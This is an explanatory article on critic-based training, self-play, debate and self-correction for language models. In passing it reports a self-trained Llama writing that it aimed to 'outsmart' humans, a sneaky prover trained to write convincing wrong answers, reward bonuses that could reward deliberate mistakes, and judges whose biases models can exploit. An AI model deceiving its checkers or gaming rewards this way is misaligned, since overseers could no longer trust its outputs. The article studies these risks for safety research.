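Suppose people have compared many short summaries but no long ones. A scoring function that gives long summaries high scores may then fit their choices as well as one that gives them low scores. Training an ordinary reward model could produce either function, so the learner might start writing long summaries without evidence that people prefer them. The pessimistic critic is instead trained to fit the recorded choices while giving the learner a low score relative to a reference model. The learner's score then improves only with changes that the recorded preferences support.

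SPAC comes with a mathematical guarantee that the learner approaches the performance of a good model. The guarantee requires the recorded data to cover the kind of answers this good model would give, but not every possible answer. It also requires at least one of the scoring functions under consideration to be close to the truth. These assumptions are much weaker than full coverage, but they are hard to verify for a language model.

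The guarantee applies to the preferences recorded in the data, so it doesn't correct a bias that the annotators share or cover an attacker who sends queries unlike those in the data. Pessimism can discourage the learner from relying on untested answers, but finding out whether those answers are good would require new labels or an outside check like RLAC's.

### Rewarding the critic for a better revision

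Unlike the critic in RLAC, which is rewarded when the learner fails, a cooperative critic is rewarded when its feedback improves the learner's answer. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) applies this idea to safety in a system called WaltzRL. WaltzRL trains on 10,000 attacks and on 10,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The critic can therefore help the learner make an unsafe answer safe or answer a request it had needlessly refused. The learner is instructed to adopt useful suggestions but to respond only to the user's original query, which should stop it from replying to the critic.

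Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train a cooperative critic for agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. Their system, ECHO, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding and buying a suitable product on a simulated shopping site. An outside reward model scores the attempt from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques.
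3. The agent tries again once for each critique, and the reward model scores the new attempts.
4. GRPO updates the agent by comparing the eight new attempts, and updates the critic by comparing the eight critiques.

If s₀ is the first score and s₁ the score after a critique, the critic's reward is

r = ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η))

with η = 0.1. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while one from 0.9 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Li and colleagues chose this formula so that the critic would look for the last small faults in a good attempt.

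The explanation is incomplete, because GRPO compares only critiques of the same first attempt. They share the same s₀, which drops out when GRPO subtracts the group average. Within a group, the logarithm still gives more weight to the difference between a nearly perfect result and a perfect one. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the step from 0.9 to 1 makes up 20% of the range in plain scores but 39% in the critic's rewards. Rewarding the critic for the plain improvement instead lowered the smaller agent's score from 90.0 to 86.7 on the shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 on simulated science experiments.

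The critiques also helped the agent more than another try alone did. Late in training on the shopping task, retrying with a critique raised the average score by 7.5 points, while retrying without one raised it by only 0.2.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to writing and research reports, which no program can mark as right or wrong. A fixed judge model with 120 billion parameters reads the query, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It scores the critique from 1 to 10 on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the learner follows it and whether the aspect it targets improves. A critic with 8 billion parameters learns from these scores through GRPO. The learner then trains on pairs in which the revision was preferred to the first answer in a separate comparison made without the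 critique.

In a test of the critic, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised the same answers under different conditions. The trained critic's feedback raised the score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, by 2.78 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97 points, and using a critique written for a different answer raised it by only 0.55, so the benefit depended on feedback specific to the answer.

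A cooperative critic and its learner can still make the effects of the judge's biases worse. If the judge gives higher scores to reassuring phrases, the critic can recommend them, the learner can add them, and both earn reward. Li and colleagues warn that errors in their reward model can mislead both the critic and the agent in this way. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, and it agreed with their judge on the best critique for 89.5% of the queries. This agreement makes a bias unique to their judge less likely, but two language models can share the same bias.

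### Does a frozen critic go stale?

The case for training the critic continuously depends on the learner's faults changing as it improves. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe failures from early, middle and late in training, and found that the common failures changed. The critic's advice also became more specific. On the shopping task, general advice fell from 62% of its critiques to 9%, while criticism of specific errors rose from 13% to 42%.

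All three teams also compared a frozen critic with one that kept learning. The table gives the agent results for the smaller model, averaged over four tasks.

| Comparison | State of the frozen critic | Frozen critic | Critic that kept learning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Biographies, Wu and colleagues | Not trained as a critic | 82.5% correct claims | 81.7% correct claims |
| Coding on HumanEval, Wu and colleagues | Not trained as a critic | 92.1% | 93.3% |
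| Agent tasks, Li and colleagues | Not trained as a critic | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| WritingBench, Kim and colleagues | Trained first, then fixed | 75.96 | 76.72 |

On biographies, the learner trained with the frozen critic was more accurate but made fewer correct claims, 17.8 per biography compared with 21.6 for the learner whose critic kept learning. It had become more accurate partly by writing less, which is a milder version of a learner staying safe by refusing everything.

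The coding difference on HumanEval is only two of its 164 problems. The share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error is more informative. For the frozen critic, this share fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. Any critic finds fewer errors as the learner improves, so a decline alone doesn't prove that the critic has become outdated. But the critic that kept learning stayed above 39%, even though its learner ended up slightly better. Wu and colleagues also found that the frozen critic increasingly proposed small variations on its earlier tests.

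The difference was much larger for agents. The paper reports that freezing the critic lowered scores by an average of 9.25 points, though its individual scores give an average loss of 8.3. With the frozen critic, the smaller agent did worse on two of the four tasks than an agent trained without any critic.

However, the first two teams froze critics that had never been trained as critics, so their results combine the harm from a critic falling behind with the harm from a critic that was weak from the start. The shopping results give some evidence of falling behind, because the agent with the frozen critic learned quickly at first and slowed down later.

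Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects, because their fixed critic had already trained on the same total number of queries. Continuing to adapt the critic added only 0.76 points. A majority of three human raters preferred the adapting system's answers on 36 of 50 prompts and the fixed-critic system's answers on 5. But the adapting system also updated its learner in three rounds, each with fresh answers, while the fixed-critic system trained its learner in one stage, so fresh answers alone could explain some of the improvement.

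A separate test supports matching the critic to its learner. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each for a different learner, and used each to improve the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic trained for that model raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 for the one trained for a small Llama model. A critic trained for an early version of a learner might similarly be less useful later in training, although a learner usually changes less during training than these models differ from each other.

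Keeping the critic up to date need not add much training time. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than an agent without a critic, mostly because the agent had to read the critiques when it tried again. None of these experiments shows that the critic has to change at every step, so for the medical summaries, a team could train the critic once on objections checked against the abstracts, then retrain it between rounds on the learner's newest summaries.

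## Other kinds of self-play for language models

Many self-play methods lack one or more of the three roles. Some have no attacker and take their queries from a fixed set. Others have no critic because a program or the rules of a game can determine who won.

| Kind of game | What the players do | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Playing against earlier versions | The learner separates good example answers from answers by its earlier self | Which answer came from the examples |
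| Preference games | Versions of the learner answer the same query | A person or model that compares two answers |
| Setting oneself tasks | One player writes problems and the other solves them | A program, a majority vote or a reward model |
| Word games | Two players hold a conversation under fixed rules | The rules |
| Arguing before a judge | One or two players defend an answer | A judge weaker than the players |

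### Playing against earlier versions

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It needs a collection of good answers but no judge. In each round, the current learner πₜ writes its own answer y′ to every query x in the collection. Training then looks for a new model π that minimises

loss = log(1 + e^−(m(y) − m(y′)))

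m(z) = λ · log(π(z | x) / πₜ(z | x))

where y is the answer from the collection and λ controls how far the new model moves from the old one. This is the DPO loss with the example answer as the permanent winner. For the dulaglutide summary, y could be a doctor's faithful version and y′ the learner's claim about weight loss.

Training stops by itself once the learner matches the examples. If y and y′ come from the same distribution, m(y) and m(y′) have the same average whatever π is. Because the loss is convex, its average then can't fall below log 2, which is already its value when π equals πₜ, so no change to the model can lower the loss further. The examples therefore limit what the learner can gain from SPIN. If the doctors usually leave out the 26-week limit, the learner will too.

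The gains can stop after one round. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, ran SPIN on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on six hard benchmarks rose from 17.7 to 19.7 in the first round and was 19.6 after the fourth. Their own method uses the three most recent versions of the learner as opponents. It also gives more weight to an example answer whose probability has fallen, since SPIN can make both the example answer and the opponent's answer less probable. With this method the average reached 20.8, and performance levelled off around the third or fourth round.

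The example answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT generated, so the results show how well a small model can imitate a stronger one. That is a reasonable use of SPIN. A team with thousands of good summaries and no judge it trusts could start with SPIN, but it would still need an attacker to find faults on queries outside the collection and a judge to improve on the examples.

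### Preferences that form a cycle

A reward model gives every answer one score, and some preferences don't fit on a single scale. Suppose three readers rank three summaries of the dulaglutide trial:

- Reader 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Reader 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Reader 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To agree with these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives the summaries equal scores and predicts an even split on each pair. If the data lack the comparison between A and C, the model fits each of the other two-thirds majorities with a reward difference of 0.69. A's reward is then 1.39 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 80% of readers prefer A to C, when only a third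 do.

Preference games use the probability that one answer beats another, without converting it to a score. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. If summary A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, a learner that always writes A usually loses to C. A learner that writes each summary a third of the time is at the equilibrium, because every summary wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture.

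In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues train a model to read two answers and predict which one people prefer. The learner then plays against a mixture of itself and its starting version, which helps it settle down instead of chasing the cycle from A to C to B. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), or SPPO, has the learner write several answers to each query and approximates the update

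πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · e^(η · P(y beats πₜ))

where η is the step size. Answers that usually beat the learner's other answers become more probable. SPPO used about 60,000 queries and a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from about 17% to 28.5%. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the cycles mattered. Fresh answers in every round could explain much of the gain.

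A preference game makes sense when readers want different things and a fixed set of queries covers the task. It does little to improve accuracy, because if all three readers like the claim about weight loss, the equilibrium will include it even if it is false.

### Setting oneself tasks

*eva* varied existing prompts. More recent systems have a model write tasks without a starting set of questions, and they differ mainly in how they get the answers.

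*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both the proposer, which writes tasks about short Python programs, and the learner, which solves them. The learner may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples and a description. A Python interpreter supplies the correct answers and rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The process began with a single program that returns its input.

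*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a model to write and solve mathematics problems. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the most common of ten answers as correct. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to ordinary instructions, using one network for both roles and a fixed reward model as the judge.

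Let s be the share of the learner's answers that are correct, a the share that agree with the majority, and R̄ the average score from the reward model. The proposer earns

Absolute Zero: 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

R-Zero: 1 − 2 · |a − ½| − repetition, but at least 0

Language Self-Play, basic version: −R̄

The repetition term is the share of the batch taken up by similar questions. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the learner gets a reward of 1 for each answer that counts as right, while in Language Self-Play its reward is the reward model's score. The table shows the reward a proposer would get if every answer scored 0 or 1 and no question resembled another.

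| Answers that count as right, out of 10 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play, basic version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Absolute Zero favours problems that the learner rarely solves, and R-Zero favours problems on which the learner's answers are split. The basic version of Language Self-Play gives the highest reward to requests that nobody could answer well.

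#### Results with an interpreter

Absolute Zero, which trains a model on tasks the model writes itself, raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 48.6 for the best earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But that model started from the general version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached only 46.8, so self-written tasks came close to curated ones here but did not beat them.

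Larger models gained more. A coding model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, one with 7 billion by 10.2 and one with 14 billion by 13.2. The smallest model also seemed to stop improving on tasks like those in training, while the larger two kept improving after 200 steps.

Training the proposer had a fairly small effect. When the general model was rewarded only in the learner's role, it averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Removing the earlier tasks that the proposer sees as examples had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8. In AdvGame's ablations, most of the benefit also remained when the attacker was not trained to attack.

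Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", in which a Llama model trained this way wrote, while solving a task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying traces from this model, but they give no rate and no comparison with the model before training, so self-play may not be the cause. The reward would not have discouraged such text, because the interpreter checks only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

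#### Results with a majority vote

R-Zero also worked well at first. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds (49.9 in the paper's main results). Training the same model on problems with human labels gave about 50.6. The score was 45.0 with an untrained proposer, so training the proposer made more difference than in Absolute Zero.

A fourth round undid part of the gain. The table also shows a version in which one network plays both roles. Gemini judged whether the majority answers were correct.

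| Round | Separate models: score | Majority answers correct | Shared model: score | Majority answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The proposer's reward makes this problem worse, since it favours questions with a close vote. But bad labels don't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated text also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

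Sharing weights clearly did harm here, although Absolute Zero shares them too. The interpreter is a likely reason for the difference. When a model misunderstands its own problem, its wrong answers can win a majority vote, but the misunderstanding doesn't affect the output of a program that the interpreter runs.

#### How Language Self-Play avoids nonsense

Language Self-Play degenerated in some runs. With one reward model, the learner earned high scores by answering most queries in Python, even when no one had asked for code. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each exchange up to 7 points, 2 for a clear request and 5 for a clear and useful answer. The learner earns R + Q, and the proposer earns −R̄ + Q̄, where Q is the quality score and Q̄ is its average for the query.

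Suppose the answers to a garbled request have an average reward of 0 and a quality score of 1, while the answers to a clear but difficult request have an average reward of 1 and a quality score of 6. Without the quality score, the proposer receives 0 for the garbled request and −1 for the clear one. Adding the quality score changes these rewards to 1 and 5. Both players now gain from a sensible exchange, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

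Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue almost indefinitely, but their benchmark results cover only the finished models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting version. The figure was 40.1% without the quality score and 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of queries. An unchanged model would win about a third, with the rest split between ties and losses.

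The quality score mattered more when self-play followed the ordinary training. Self-play with the score raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, whereas the basic version lowered it to 40.0%. Much of the gain came from Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and results on typical chatbot queries got worse. Kuba and colleagues also switched to a different reward model for these experiments, because higher scores from the one used during development had not led to better benchmark results. "Data-free" training of this kind still depends on the preferences used to build the reward model.

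#### Whether the gains last

Newer work mostly tries to connect self-set tasks better to outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as "ungrounded" and adds a few human-written examples and a filter for problems of medium difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has its models use a search engine to write and answer questions. *LongZero* (2026) reports that researchers have also extended self-set tasks to games and agents.

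These additions address a known weakness, but they don't show that improvement can continue for long. Huang told VentureBeat, in *Forget data labeling*, that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models. Team-based self-play levelled off even though its example answers never changed. *Phantom Gains* found in 2026 that self-training rarely made previously unsolved problems solvable.

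Having a model set its own tasks is a good alternative to a three-role loop when a program can check the answers, because the team then has no critic to train. Without such a program, a short run of this self-play before ordinary training looks safer than a long one. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with R-Zero and then on human labels scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labels alone.

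### Word games with fixed rules

In the game Adversarial Taboo, only the attacker knows a target word. It tries to get the defender to say the word without realising, but may not say the word first or at any other point. If the word is "placebo", the attacker might steer the conversation towards how doctors test a new drug. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it, and loses if it uses the word in an ordinary reply or announces a wrong guess. If neither player wins within a set number of turns, the game is a draw.

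A program can decide the winner by searching the conversation for the word. This makes the verdict very cheap and hard to dispute, and a large vocabulary keeps the topics varied. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used the game to train models in a method called SPAG:

1. GPT-4 plays both sides for 30,000 common words, and the model learns to imitate the winners so that it follows the rules.
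2. The model plays against a copy of itself.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the winners' moves more probable. The losers' moves are left out because training on them was unstable.
4. The model also practises on ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability, and then plays another round.

The table shows the average over eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning.

| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Baichuan 2, 13 billion parameters |
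|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then ordinary instructions | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Some skill carried over, but self-play added only 1.4 points on Llama and 1.0 on Baichuan. The rest of the gain came from imitating GPT-4 and training on ordinary instructions. On Llama, the largest gains were on tests of logic and school science. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

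Competition seems to matter, since training on two cooperative guessing games left Llama slightly below its untrained score. But one of those games covered a much narrower range of topics, so the comparison isn't well controlled. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to bluff or cheat to win, but they did not test for this.

A team that wants somewhat better general reasoning could add a word game as a training stage with little extra effort. The game doesn't train the model to stay faithful to an abstract, so the medical summaries would still need their own training loop.

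### Arguing before a judge

A learner usually can't respond to a critic before the verdict, but in a debate both sides can reply. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two models defend different answers to a question and respond to each other until a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's false claims. Irving et al. hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

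Debate could let a judge settle questions that it couldn't answer alone. For the dulaglutide summary, one debater might defend the claim about weight loss, and the other might quote the line about BMI. The judge then has to read only that line instead of the whole paper. Irving and colleagues compare this with complexity theory, where a judge with limited time can check proofs for problems in a class called NP. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class, but trained models aren't guaranteed to play perfectly.

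The debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, while both debaters saw the whole picture. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The debaters chose their moves by search and used no language, so the experiment tests the structure of the game more than persuasion.

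Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. Quotations checked against the story probably helped. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges became more accurate when models trained to win debates, but not when a single model trained to persuade them without an opponent.

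#### Answers that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a different game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The prover has two roles:

- As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
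- As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The verifier learns from both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and the provers then train against the new verifier. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. People working under a time limit also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although no people took part in the training. A model trained only for correctness solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to check.

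This game suits a team whose users have to check the answers themselves. It needs stored correct answers during training, so it can't replace the outside check in a three-role loop. The sneaky prover also gets good at writing convincing wrong answers, which is a reason to keep it away from users.

#### Flaws buried in long arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can present an argument so long that nobody, including that debater, knows where the mistake is. Suppose a 100-step reanalysis of the dulaglutide data concludes that patients lost weight, but one step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If it challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance the step is sound, and the judge will probably side with the dishonest debater.

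In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change what the honest side has to do. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. To win, the prover has to show that a particular claim's probability is too high or too low. In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are correct is 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without finding the mistake. The prover can't easily show that any of the estimates is wrong if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

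Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. A chain of 100 essential steps is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole chain is right from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would need an argument with fewer essential steps or several independent lines of support, and many true claims may have no such argument. The proof also concerns idealised players, so the result is only a reason to test the protocol on trained models.

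Debate is most attractive when the learner knows much more than any available judge and no program or reference can settle the question. For the medical summaries, a critic that quotes the abstract is simpler and needs less computation, because the relevant evidence fits on one page.

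## How critic feedback goes wrong and how to notice it

A rising reward doesn't show that critic feedback is working, because the judge that produces the reward may itself have failed. To notice this, a trainer also needs a record of each answer before and after its critique, scores from a judge not used in training, and saved versions of every model. Most documented failures show up in at least one of these.

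### Feedback that adds no information

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews its own answer without a source, a test result or a second opinion. The model has no new information, though it may still catch a small mistake. But a request for a review also hints that something is wrong, and a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will change some of both.

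Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under this rule, the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and it can correct a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question just by switching. The table shows accuracy with and without this rule on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

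| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice without help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so much on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

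A weak first prompt can also make self-correction appear to help. Huang and colleagues reran the Self-Refine test in which a model must include a list of given concepts in a text. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. A fair comparison must also account for computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

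Newer models give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, the effect of revising is

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · recovery − a · harm

where recovery is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and harm is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, repairing 381 answers and spoiling 44. That looks harmless until one notices that it started with only 230 right answers, so it spoiled 19.1% of them. With the same two rates, a learner that began at 90% accuracy would lose about 14 points, and the break-even point is an accuracy of 65%. The rates would probably change as the learner improved, but a revision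 step that helps early in training can clearly start to do damage later.

The wording of the revision request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pressed the model harder to switch added more harmful changes than useful ones.

Self-correction works better when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct without spoiling any right answers, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of all its answers. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard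 reasoning tasks, the same Claude model repaired 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. Only 35% were right to begin with, so it spoiled more than a third of its right answers. The study compares one attempt with two or three steps of work and doesn't include majority voting, so extra computation could explain part of the gains.

Training can also teach a model to correct itself if the trainer has the correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own successful corrections. The model still changed many right answers to wrong ones. When they added examples in which the first and second attempts were both right, it mostly stopped changing its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn full reward by getting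 the first attempt right and copying it.

Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so the model has real mistakes to practise on. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. On the MATH benchmark, the second attempt went from 11.2 points worse than the first to 4.4 points better. Nearly all of this improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that the model repaired rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

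The bonus could teach the model to make mistakes on purpose so that it can correct them. If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a correction earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, the same as without the bonus. Trainers who use such a bonus should still monitor first-attempt accuracy.

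The most useful record for noticing all these problems is a count of the four possible outcomes of revision: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong. The net change alone can mislead. In one of Zhang's runs, an OLMo model had 533 right answers both before and after revision because its checking step had kept every answer it could apply a decision to. Revising nearly everything is just as suspicious. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing.

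The surest remedy is to give the critic new information, such as the dulaglutide abstract. Where none is available, a program can try to predict which answers are worth revising. In Zhang's experiments, this raised one Qwen model's score on BoolQ from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer would have lowered it to 72.3%. But a similar program blocked every useful revision by another Qwen model on a test of causal reasoning, leaving its score at 56.1% instead of 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and a trainer would need labelled examples from the same task to know whether such a program would block harmful revisions or useful ones.

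### A model that favours its own text

Language models tend to rate their own writing highly, but that writing may be better, so the preference isn't always a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer a text because they recognise it as their own. They showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each pair had one summary by the model itself and one by another model or a person.

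GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without any training for the task. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. The researchers also swapped the labels that told the judge who had written each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary mislabelled as their own. On the other, the labels made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues consider recognition a plausible but unproven cause of the preference.

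Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed many verdicts. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. A preference pair from a single comparison by a weak judge may therefore mostly reflect which answer came first.

Self-preference matters more when a model revises its answer repeatedly. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured self-preference as the model's score for its own answer minus the true score, averaged over many answers. The models translated sentences into English, then criticised and rewrote their translations for ten rounds, keeping a rewrite only if they gave it a higher score. Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one.

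In one example, the original sentence reports mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translation describes four rats without diabetes that had developed the disease, which reverses the finding. A human rater scored the first version and its two rewrites at −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them at −11, −10 and 0, where 0 means a perfect translation, although its rewrites had changed a few words and left the error in place.

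Over ten rounds of translation from Yoruba, GPT-4's average bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. These figures are based on one student's ratings of 50 examples, but an automatic comparison with reference translations gave the same general result for four languages.

The bias would grow somewhat even with an impartial judge. Suppose every rewrite is as good as the first draft and the judge's scores contain random errors. Keeping a rewrite only when its score goes up means keeping the luckiest score so far. With eleven independent scores, the highest is on average about 1.6 standard deviations too high. This selection can't explain the bias before any rewriting, which must come from favouritism or leniency. The increase over ten rounds could come from selection or from the judge's favouritism or leniency.

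A trainer can check whether luck inflated the scores by asking the judge to score the final answers again without the history. If it did, the scores will fall. If they stay high, a different model should score the same answers. The sign to look for in the training record is a gap between the learner's own scores and an outside judge's that widens from round to round.

Xu and colleagues recommend larger models and accurate outside feedback as remedies. Loops in 2026 let the learner grade itself less often, though the separation between roles may be slight, as it was between GPT-5's two roles in CriticGen.

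### Different models with the same blind spots

Replacing the judge with a different model helps only if the new model makes different mistakes, and its accuracy doesn't reveal whether it does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that both models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give each option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means they always agree.

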